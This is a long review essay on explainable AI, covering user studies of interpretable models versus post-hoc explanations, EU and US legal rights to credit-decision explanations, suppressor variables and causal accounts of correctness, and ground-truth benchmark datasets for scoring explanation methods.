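*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using a linear regression. Some had a model with two features (bathrooms and square feet), and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and the other half saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

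In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices. About a fifth of them worked without a model, for comparison. The others guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without coefficients. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because people's adjustments made their estimates less accurate on average than the model's.

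The last apartment tested whether people would correct a bad prediction. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, as much as for 350 square feet, so its prediction for this apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave nearly the same result.

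The other two experiments help to explain it. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price on their own before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model, except among those who saw the message, where there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. People may also have stuck to the model's high figure because they had just guessed it, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step.

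The "black box" in these experiments was the same linear model with its coefficients hidden, and nobody received a post-hoc explanation of it. The results therefore suggest that showing people a model does not always help, but the experiments did not compare interpretable models with explained black boxes. The participants were also members of the public who had seen about twenty apartments, whereas a loan officer might use the same scorecard every day.

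The readable model helped the researchers themselves know which apartments it would misprice, because they could see how much a bathroom added to its price estimate. Reading a model carefully before anyone uses it may help more than displaying it next to every decision, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the details until a user asks for them.

### Students and houses

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested 168 people who work in schools and 168 who work in the property business. The school models predicted which Portuguese students would fail, and the housing models predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for $645,000 or more. Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without SHAP.

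For each model, participants predicted its output for one case and named the feature that mattered most to it overall. On neither task did the interpretable models differ significantly from the black boxes. Participants also found the interpretable models more confusing. (Bell and colleagues' discussion says there was no difference on any of their four measures, but their results show a significant difference in confusion in both fields.)

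The decision tree did worst on the second task. In the school survey, 78% of people with the tree named the right feature, compared with 96% of people with the black box and SHAP. In the housing survey, no more than 30 of the 76 people with the tree chose the same answer, so at most 39% can have been right, compared with 85% for both linear regression and the black box with SHAP. Many people picked the feature at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch.

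This task put trees at a disadvantage, because every participant also saw how important each feature was to the model overall. That display already contained the answer, so adding the tree diagram mostly just risked distracting people from it. Even the black box without SHAP therefore came with an explanation. The result of the first task is harder for supporters of interpretable models to dismiss. Anyone can find a tree's output by following its branches, yet people with a tree did no better than people with a black box.

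Bell and colleagues add that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. On the housing data, the best black box, XGBoost, had a precision of 0.85 in the top-ranked quarter of houses, against 0.78 for the best interpretable model. But the participants worked with a different black box, a random forest, which scored 0.78, the same as the decision tree.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

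*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared a readable model with post-hoc explanations of a black box on the same loan decision. The study asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group of 100 got no explanation. The second saw a scorecard, made from a logistic regression, with points for each of six features. The other two groups saw explanations of a neural network. One got Shapley values for the six features, and the other got two counterfactuals, which gave the loan amount and the duration that would have led to approval.

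The two models were about equally accurate, with an AUC of 0.8. John-Mathews chose an applicant for whom both would have had the same Shapley explanation. Participants first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they could do something, and then answered two factual questions about it.

| Average score | No explanation | Scorecard | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel they understand the algorithm (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
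| Know whether a feature counted for or against them (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Feel able to change their application (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Know which changes would help (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Feel able to predict other decisions (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Predict other decisions correctly (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People given Shapley values felt better able to change their application than people without an explanation, but they knew hardly any more about which changes would help. These ordinary applicants made the mistake that Bilodeau and colleagues warn against with their theorem. People given the scorecard felt better able to change their application and also knew more about which changes would help.

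Some of the correct answers went against common sense. Asking for €3,500 would have improved the applicant's chances, but asking for €1,000 would not. This probably explains why people without an explanation did so badly on these questions. An odd model is a good test because people can't pass it by giving plausible answers.

The choice of questions also affected the ranking. The Shapley group did best when asked whether a feature had counted for or against the applicant, which is what Shapley values show. The last pair of questions concerned property and earlier loans, and the counterfactuals mentioned neither. John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals distract people, since the counterfactual group scored lower than people who had no explanation (0.56 against 0.78, p = 0.02). But the paper makes 18 such comparisons. If they were independent and no explanation had any effect, the chance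 of at least one result this strong would still be about 30%.

The scorecard's advantage on the questions about changes is too large to leave that kind of doubt. But the scorecard had only six features, and people might learn less from one with 23.

The way an interpretable model is presented also affects how people use it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as a set of alternative conditions or as a sum of points. Both versions always gave the same answer, but people relied more on the points version and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole-number points with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the conditions. Whole numbers make a scorecard easy to use, but they may also lead people to follow it without thinking.

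### Why people feel helped when they aren't

A person who misreads an explanation usually gets no sign of it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people to judge statements that followed from an explanation and statements that went beyond it. For example, a loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual that a shorter loan would have led to approval, but not that duration was the most important feature. All the explanations described simple, transparent models faithfully.

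People understood feature importance scores and pictures of the model's decision boundary best, but these were also the explanations they most often read too much into. Those who did so were more confident than those who noticed that the explanation left information out. A faithful explanation can therefore leave someone with a false belief about the model, and that person would still rate the explanation highly in a satisfaction survey.

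Explanations can also raise people's confidence without further improving their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three stages: alone, then with an AI's answer, then with an explanation of that answer. They knew the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose when they saw the answer and levelled off when they saw the explanation, while their confidence rose only at the last stage.

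*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that people followed an AI's predictions more often when a neutrally worded explanation accompanied them, but that explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 16 of the 30. If an explanation persuades the person to switch to the AI's answer on 10 more of them, regardless of who is right, the person gains 5.3 correct answers on average and loses 4.7. To improve accuracy substantially, the explanation would have to be more persuasive when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

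People can misjudge even how long a task took them. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of software for detecting brief awakenings during sleep, one participant said the work "went much faster" with "white box" help, but it took about twice as long as with "black box" help. The extra time may have been useful, because some participants said the explanations made them look again at their decisions.

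Much of the medical evidence consists of ratings. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that clinicians found explanations useful in 20 of 22 assessments, with mixed findings in the other two. The review cites this as evidence that explanations are valuable when researchers measure clinical usefulness rigorously. But the measures it lists are mainly scales of perceived usefulness and confidence.

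Sokol and Flach use an older distinction between functional understanding, such as knowing that a switch turns on a light, and structural understanding, such as knowing how the circuit works. Bell and colleagues argue that users may need only the first kind, just as people can operate a television without knowing how it works. This is reasonable for someone who only needs to anticipate the model. A person who wants to know whether a refusal was a mistake may need the second kind, so an experiment should test the kind of understanding its users need:

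| What participants do | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the explanation | They like it or feel they understand | Whether they have understood the model |
| Predict the model's output | They know what the model does in such cases | Whether they would notice that the model is wrong |
| Choose a change that reverses a decision | They can act on the explanation | Whether they understand features outside the test |
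| Make decisions with the model's help | The combination of person and model works | Whether the explanation helped, unless another group sees only the prediction |
| Review planted mistakes | They can catch that kind of mistake | How often such mistakes occur in practice |

### Few studies compare both approaches

It is hard to find user studies from 2025 and 2026 that directly compare an interpretable model with an explained black box. The sleep study comes close, because the same people used both a "white box" and a "black box" system. But the "white box" was a system that displayed explanations, which doesn't make its model interpretable, and the "black box" gave no explanations.

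Most of the others test one approach. Festor, Birbil and Faisal (2026) compare feature importance scores with two kinds of counterfactual and describe experiments on the subtypes of post-hoc explanation as "largely nonexistent". *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares versions of Shapley values with each other and with no explanation. It also tests whether automatic measures of an explanation predict how clear people find it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studies dermatology staff and 104 lay people working with interpretable, concept-based models. Some of the participants can correct the concepts.

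*The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) assigned 240 people to advice from a human expert, a "white-box" AI or a "black-box" AI. The descriptions of the two AI systems differed only in what they said about transparency, with a picture of a decision tree for the white-box system and a neural network for the black-box one. The experiment measured people's willingness to share data, so it tested how they react to a promise of transparency, not whether they could understand either system.

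A fair comparison is difficult partly because it needs two models that predict equally well and, ideally, agree on the test cases. Otherwise people might do better with one model simply because its predictions are better. John-Mathews solved this by using a single suitable applicant, but that leaves only one test case.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets a refused borrower demand an explanation. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

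The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

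Publishing an interpretable model therefore doesn't automatically satisfy the GDPR. A short scorecard with the applicant's points filled in probably would, but an additive model with dozens of curves would need a summary. For a black box, a counterfactual that the bank has checked on the model itself is close to what the court suggested. Shapley values are a worse fit because they don't tell the applicant what different data would have changed. An explanation taken from a surrogate may not describe the principles that the company "actually applied".

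Lawyers and other experts disagree about Shapley values too. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires, some experts thought that SHAP plots helped people understand the model, while others found them uninformative or possibly misleading. One view was that customers could use the plots to contest a decision even without understanding them, because they show where to ask further questions.

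A company can't avoid the duty just by calling its model a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side. This rule applies to secret scorecards as much as to neural networks.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to certain high-risk systems. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association,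 notes that these include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It therefore mainly extends the right to decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output, which the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not cover.

Either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation could convey the main elements of such a decision, and the Act doesn't require the model itself to be interpretable. But neither a scorecard nor a set of Shapley values explains the AI system's role. To explain that role, the bank has to tell the applicant whether an employee reviewed the score, what else the employee considered and whether they could overrule the score.

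It is debatable whether applicants can already use this right in December 2026. The Council of the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, on 29 June 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the package left the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged and postponed only some duties and categories of system. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in its *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit assessment.

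William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) quotes the Commission's original proposal, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. But Section 1 contains the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. If the final law keeps that postponement, a bank could reply that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk. The dispute matters less for fully automated refusals, because the GDPR already covers them.

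### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application has to give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness, so an explanation has to be faithful but doesn't have to be plausible.

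The commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants, or compared with applicants who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results. Suppose a recent inquiry adds 0.30 to an applicant's log-odds of default and a low risk estimate adds 0.62 (all numbers in this example are invented):

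| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent inquiry | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| External risk estimate | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the risk estimate is the main reason, with a difference of 0.42 against 0.20 for the inquiry. When the comparison is with those who just passed, the main reason is the inquiry, at 0.45 against 0.37 for the risk estimate. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so for a model with 23 features the choice of comparison can determine which factors appear in the letter.

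For an additive model without pair functions, comparing an applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants gives exactly the Shapley values that treat features as independent. The interpretable model and SHAP therefore lead to the same letter. A black box has no separate factor scores to compare, so the lender needs a post-hoc method, such as the same version of Shapley values, to find the reasons.

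The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for the rule, wrote in a 2022 circular that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The circular allows post-hoc explanations but says lenders must be able to validate the explanations' accuracy, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B.

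The US rule requires less than many applicants would want. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short or how long would have been enough. Shapley values can satisfy this rule if the lender can show that they identify the right factors, but John-Mathews's participants learned almost nothing from them about what to change.

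## What it means for an explanation to be correct

US lenders must be able to validate the reasons they give for refusing credit, so they need to know what makes a reason correct. An explanation can be judged by at least three standards. It can match what the model computes, which is called faithfulness. It can match how the data came about, for example by naming what leads borrowers to default. Or it can match the reasons people would give, which is called plausibility.

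Readers easily take an explanation that is correct about a model to be correct about the world too. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that when people hear that a feature was important to a model, they assume it is related to the outcome in the world. If a method highlights a brain region in a model of a neurological disease, for instance, researchers will typically discuss the region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease, though the method may have examined only the model.

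### A useful feature that predicts nothing by itself

The standards can conflict even for a model with two weights. Suppose a clinic diagnoses an illness from a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, a situation that Wilming and colleagues also describe. Let z be +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. Let d be +1 for the sex with the higher normal level and −1 for the other. The illness is equally common in both sexes. The measured level is x1 = z + d, and the patient's file records sex as x2 = d. This gives four equally common kinds of patient:

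| Illness (z) | Normal level (d) | Marker (x1 = z + d) | Sex (x2 = d) | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The rule x1 − x2 diagnoses every patient correctly. With the marker alone, the clinic has to guess for every patient whose level is 0, so it is right 75% of the time. With sex alone, it is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Sex is a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the illness but improves the diagnosis by cancelling noise in the marker. The rule gives sex as much weight as the marker, with the opposite sign.

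Whether an explanation should mention sex depends on the standard:

| Standard | Should the explanation mention sex? |
|---|---|
| What the model computes | Yes. For patients with a level of 0, a wrong entry for sex reverses the diagnosis. |
| How the data came about | Not as a sign of illness, because the illness is equally common in both sexes. Sex belongs in the account only as an influence on the marker. |
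| What people would give as reasons | It depends on the person. A specialist who knows the normal levels would mention sex, but a patient might expect to hear only about the marker. |

The explanation "The marker is one unit above the normal level for this patient's sex" could satisfy all three standards. Much of the conflict between them comes from giving each feature a single score, which can't show that sex matters only as a correction to the marker. For the ill patient with a marker level of 0, SHAP with independently varied features attributes the whole prediction to sex and none to the marker, because 0 is the average level.

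### A call for formal definitions

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers usually invent an explanation method first and look for uses afterwards. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so nobody can tell when it highlights the wrong ones.

As a minimum requirement, Haufe and colleagues propose the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label:

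feature j gets importance ⇒ x_j and y are not independent

The requirement allows a method to ignore a feature that is associated with the label, but not to assign importance to one that isn't, such as sex in the clinic's model.

Most popular methods fail this test. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the methods' outputs on a more general version of the example, with normally distributed noise and an adjustable correlation between the features. Explanations from gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and partial dependence plots all involved the suppressor. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Sometimes the suppressor's weight is larger only because of the units.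 If the clinic's files recorded sex as +⅓ and −⅓, the weight on sex would have to be −3.

A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero, and all of them use statistics of the training data. The simplest, Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. Since all the averages in the clinic's table are zero, the covariance is the average of feature times output, which is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1 for the marker and (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0 for sex.

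Haufe and colleagues also object to a common test of faithfulness, which removes a feature and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. If the clinic replaces everyone's sex with 0, accuracy drops from 100% to 75%, so explanations that highlight sex score well on the test.

They want developers to first find out what particular users need to know. Developers would then turn that need into a formal requirement, design a method to meet it, prove what they can about the method and test it on data with known explanations. Developers would work on secondary qualities such as robustness only after those steps. Different users would need different definitions of a correct explanation.

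### The weight is right about the model

Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output, however they are related in the world. By this reasoning, a weight of −1 on sex correctly describes the model, and Pattern's score of zero is wrong. A clinic that trusted the zero might stop checking that field for typing errors.

Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of the inputs a model uses, for example to remove the others, but they argue that most people want to know more. If a hiring model has a weight on sex, a regulator needs to know whether the model uses sex as a sign of job performance or to subtract an irrelevant difference from another feature, and the weight doesn't show which.

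The claim that the clinic's model "uses" sex is ambiguous. The model diagnoses illness in half of the patients of each sex, so its output is unrelated to sex despite the large weight on it. Deleting sex from the model could make it less fair, because a rule that diagnosed illness in everyone with a level above 0 would miss every ill patient of the sex with the lower normal level.

*Feature salience* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in photographs. A network may respond to a watermark either because it appears mostly on pictures of one class, a shortcut that fails elsewhere, or because the network needs to subtract it from the image underneath. A saliency map can highlight the watermark in both cases. Testing the network on pictures without watermarks is more informative, because a network that has only learned to subtract them doesn't necessarily perform worse.

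The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of the weight but not of the usual way of reading it.

### When association is the wrong test

The statistical association property also excludes features that matter only in combination. In the earlier example, borrowers default when they have either a new job or a new address but not both. Neither feature is associated with default by itself, so a method with the property can't assign importance to either.

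Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that judging features one at a time is not enough. Their own example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. They simulate the glucose reading G as

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 125, these assumptions imply an 81% chance of diabetes if the patient ate 30 grams of carbohydrate, but only 3% if the patient ate 60 grams. The larger breakfast accounts for the high reading, so there is less need for diabetes to explain it.

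Ordinary Shapley values therefore count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects people from the disease. Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values remove this effect by scoring carbohydrates as if somebody had set the glucose level artificially instead of observing it. A level set this way carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates score zero. cc-Shapley values include the correction for breakfast in the importance of glucose instead.

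In a second simulation, a high body mass index was associated with a higher risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values made it look protective, while cc-Shapley values linked it to higher risk, as expected.

The method needs a causal diagram showing which variables influence which, and drawing one often takes expert knowledge. Its formula also uses the real outcomes rather than the outputs of the model being explained, so two different models of the same data get the same explanation. It is a way to learn about diabetes, but a patient couldn't use it to check what a particular model did.

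### Explanations as sources of hypotheses

Scientists use explanations of models to learn about the world. Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues that this is justified even when the explanations are approximate. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. For the second purpose, an explanation has to suggest a hypothesis that researchers can test with other evidence. Oh uses the term *bounded factivity* for explanations that are true within stated limits, like the simplified models scientists have always used.

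Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained neural networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. They used several post-hoc methods to see what the networks responded to. The best network responded to alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures, whereas researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which produce insulin.

Klein and colleagues then turned what they saw into measurements, such as the distance between fat cells and the pancreas's clusters of hormone-producing cells. They tested these measurements with statistical models that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index. In people with diabetes, the clusters were significantly closer to fat cells.

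An expert who judged these explanations by plausibility might have rejected them for neglecting the beta cells. But the evidence for the finding about fat cells comes from the measurements, so the finding would hold even if the explanations had misdescribed the network. The study's success is therefore weak evidence that the explanations were correct. The finding is also an association and doesn't establish that fat cells contribute to the disease.

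Oh acknowledges that the defence relies mainly on this one case and offers no measurable criteria for how approximate an explanation may be. A stronger case for post-hoc methods would also include the explanations that led researchers nowhere. The defence also doesn't apply to a refused loan, because the applicant can't run a follow-up study to check whether the bank's explanation was a good lead.

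### A perfect model with a perfect explanation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the follow-up study would remain necessary even if models and explanations improved. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produces the outcomes.

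They work through three cases:

- DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half of their performance.
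- Suppose a network relies on how technicians position patients, and that sick patients are positioned differently at every hospital where anyone can test it. A network that relies on the disease itself would make the same predictions there, so more testing of this kind can't tell the two apart. Researchers would have to create an exception, for instance by positioning every patient identically.
- Suppose a model is right about every possible input. It could still reach its answers by different steps from those that produce the outcomes in the world, and a faithful explanation would describe the model's steps.

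The clinic's table can also illustrate the reverse of the last problem, where one model fits two different situations. Let x1 be a household's income and x2 its expenses, both in thousands of dollars above or below the national average. Let d be the local price level, which raises incomes and expenses equally. The label is income minus expenses, so it shows whether the household saves or overspends relative to the average. The four rows, the rule and the explanation of the rule are the same as before. But a household that cuts its expenses and keeps its income will save more, while changing the sex in a patient's file will not cure the patient. Nothing in the data, the model or the explanation shows which of these situations the table came from.

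(Expenses also have no association with the label in this table, so the statistical association property would exclude a real cause. Wilming and colleagues considered such exact cancellations in 2021 and judged them rather irrelevant in practice.)

Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work but can't establish how it does work. Even a serious suggestion needs outside support, such as an existing theory or a possible experiment. This view is stricter than Oh's earlier defence but compatible with it, since the measurements in the pancreas study supplied outside evidence.

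Oh and Jin argue that when researchers build causal knowledge into a model so that a faithful explanation of it also describes the world, the explanation only returns that knowledge. They add that constraining which steps a model takes does not determine how it carries out each step.

### Is the missing standard a causal model?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes further than the call for many definitions and argues that the true *structural causal model* is a correct explanation to test others against. Researchers often blame their disagreements on the lack of such an explanation. The model gives an equation for how each variable depends on its causes and a distribution for the outside influences. For the clinic, the equations are x1 = z + d, x2 = d and label = z, with z and d drawn at random.

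Karimi sorts requests for explanations into six questions, two each about the data, the model and individual decisions. Two theorems show that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six correctly, and that anyone with a different causal model will get at least one wrong.

Both results depend heavily on what Karimi defines or assumes at the start. Karimi defines a correct answer as the one that the true causal model gives, so the first theorem follows almost immediately. For the second, Karimi assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two causal models under consideration, which is nearly the conclusion. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, a target that researchers approach without expecting to reach it. Karimi can fairly define correctness by such a target, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer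 this target to another.

A second difficulty is that there are two causal models, one of the world and one of the model being explained. The clinic's equations hold whether it diagnoses people with x1 − x2 or with x1 alone, so they can't explain a diagnosis without the rule the clinic uses. Karimi recognises this and uses the world's causal model for questions about the environment and the model's own for questions about its internal workings. But an explanation that matches the model's own causal model is a faithful one, so the distinction between faithfulness and truth about the world remains.

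The causal models of the world and of a neural network are also hard to use for different reasons. Even unlimited data often leave several possible causal diagrams of the world, and unmeasured causes can make the chosen one wrong. Engineers already have every operation in a neural network, but there can be billions of them, so Karimi wants methods that group them into concepts people can understand. Whether a grouping is understandable depends on the reader, and Karimi discusses the objection that causal equations may not suit human reasoning. People ask questions such as "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?", which are difficult to express with a fixed set of variables.

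Karimi's argument is strongest when someone wants advice. For the patient with a glucose reading of 125 after 30 grams of carbohydrate, a model that has learned the correct probabilities predicts an 81% chance of diabetes. Changing the 30 on the form to 60 lowers the prediction to 3%, so this counterfactual is faithful to the model. But if the patient had really eaten 60 grams, the reading would have been 137, and the prediction would still have been 81%. Predicting the effect of the larger breakfast requires both the model and the knowledge that breakfast raises glucose.

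Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for people who only want to detect patterns or biases, and that the causal knowledge required depends on the purpose. This position is close to that of Haufe and colleagues.

### What a readable model settles

Oh and Jin write about opaque models, but their argument applies equally to readable ones. An interpretable model is already a perfectly faithful explanation of itself. Anyone can read the rule x1 − x2 in full, but it doesn't show whether x2 is a correction, as in the clinic, or a cause, as in the household.

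Haufe and colleagues make the same criticism of linear models, additive models and decision trees, and conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is misleading. That conclusion goes too far if interpretability means following a calculation, since a person can follow the clinic's rule but not an ensemble of 300 trees. But they are right that a person can follow a calculation without knowing why its terms are there.

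The FICO scorecard has the same limits. The 2 points for having 12 or fewer satisfactory accounts are a correct reason for a refusal under the US rule, but they don't show that opening a thirteenth account would make the applicant more likely to repay.

The card alone doesn't show whether a thirteenth account would improve the score. Applying for one may create a new credit inquiry, and an inquiry within the past month also adds 2 points, so the applicant's total might stay the same at first. A loan officer can work this out from the card only if they know how credit applications work. With a black box and a post-hoc explanation, the officer would need the same knowledge and would also have to find out whether the explanation was faithful.

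## Datasets built so that the correct explanation is known

The FICO data include who defaulted, but not the correct explanation of a refusal. To score explanations as easily as predictions, researchers have to create data for which the correct explanation is known. They have planted the deciding features in artificial images, used models whose rule anyone can read, removed one part of an object at a time to see how a model reacts, and asked people to mark the relevant part of a picture. Each approach depends on a different assumption, and a method that scores near the top on one dataset can score near the bottom on another.

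### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated images in which they knew which pixels reveal the class. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, as in the game Tetris. In most of the tasks, the program adds the shape to a background:

image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

The constant α (alpha) sets how clearly the shape stands out. The program also saves the positions of the shape's pixels, and these positions are the correct explanation. There are four tasks:

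| Task | How the image shows its class | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right | Pixels of both positions |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it | Pixels of both positions |
| Moved and rotated | A T or an L at a random place and angle | Pixels of the shape in this image |
| XOR | Both shapes are always there. In one class they are both bright or both dark, in the other one is bright and one is dark | Pixels of both shapes |

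In the first two tasks, the correct explanation includes both positions because an empty top left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right.

The shapes in the XOR task matter only in combination, like the borrowers' new jobs and new addresses. No single pixel is associated with the class, so a method with Haufe and colleagues' statistical association property couldn't highlight any pixels. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting features as important if they linked them to the class when they built the dataset.

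The backgrounds are white noise, smoothed noise or grey photographs. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a model can use a background pixel as a suppressor variable, subtracting it from a nearby pixel of the shape to cancel the noise.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network, and chose α so that the models classified at least 80% of new images correctly. They then scored 16 post-hoc methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For comparison, they scored four maps that do not depend on the model: random numbers, the image itself and the outputs of two edge filters, which highlight sharp changes in brightness.

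On the linear task, the choice of model being explained usually made little difference. On the non-linear tasks, the scores varied more and no method was best throughout. Most methods scored lower with smoothed background noise than with white noise. With smoothed noise, one of the edge filters beat nearly all the explanation methods on the moved-and-rotated task and the XOR task. PatternNet, which extends the idea behind Pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear task and best on XOR, but worse when the shapes moved around.

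The moved-and-rotated task was easy for the edge filter. The networks needed an α of 0.575 to learn it with white noise, compared with 0.03 for the linear task, so the shapes were very conspicuous. Clark and colleagues advise caution about these results. An edge filter draws the same map whatever the model computes, so the comparison shows that many methods are poor at finding the planted shape, but not that they misdescribe the model.

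### Questions about coloured objects

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) pairs each picture with questions, so the correct region depends on both the picture and the question. An edge filter, which uses only the picture, would do badly on this test. The dataset has 10,000 rendered scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A network has to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The correct explanation is stored as a mask, a list of all the pixels that belong to that sphere. A question about another object in the same scene has a different mask.

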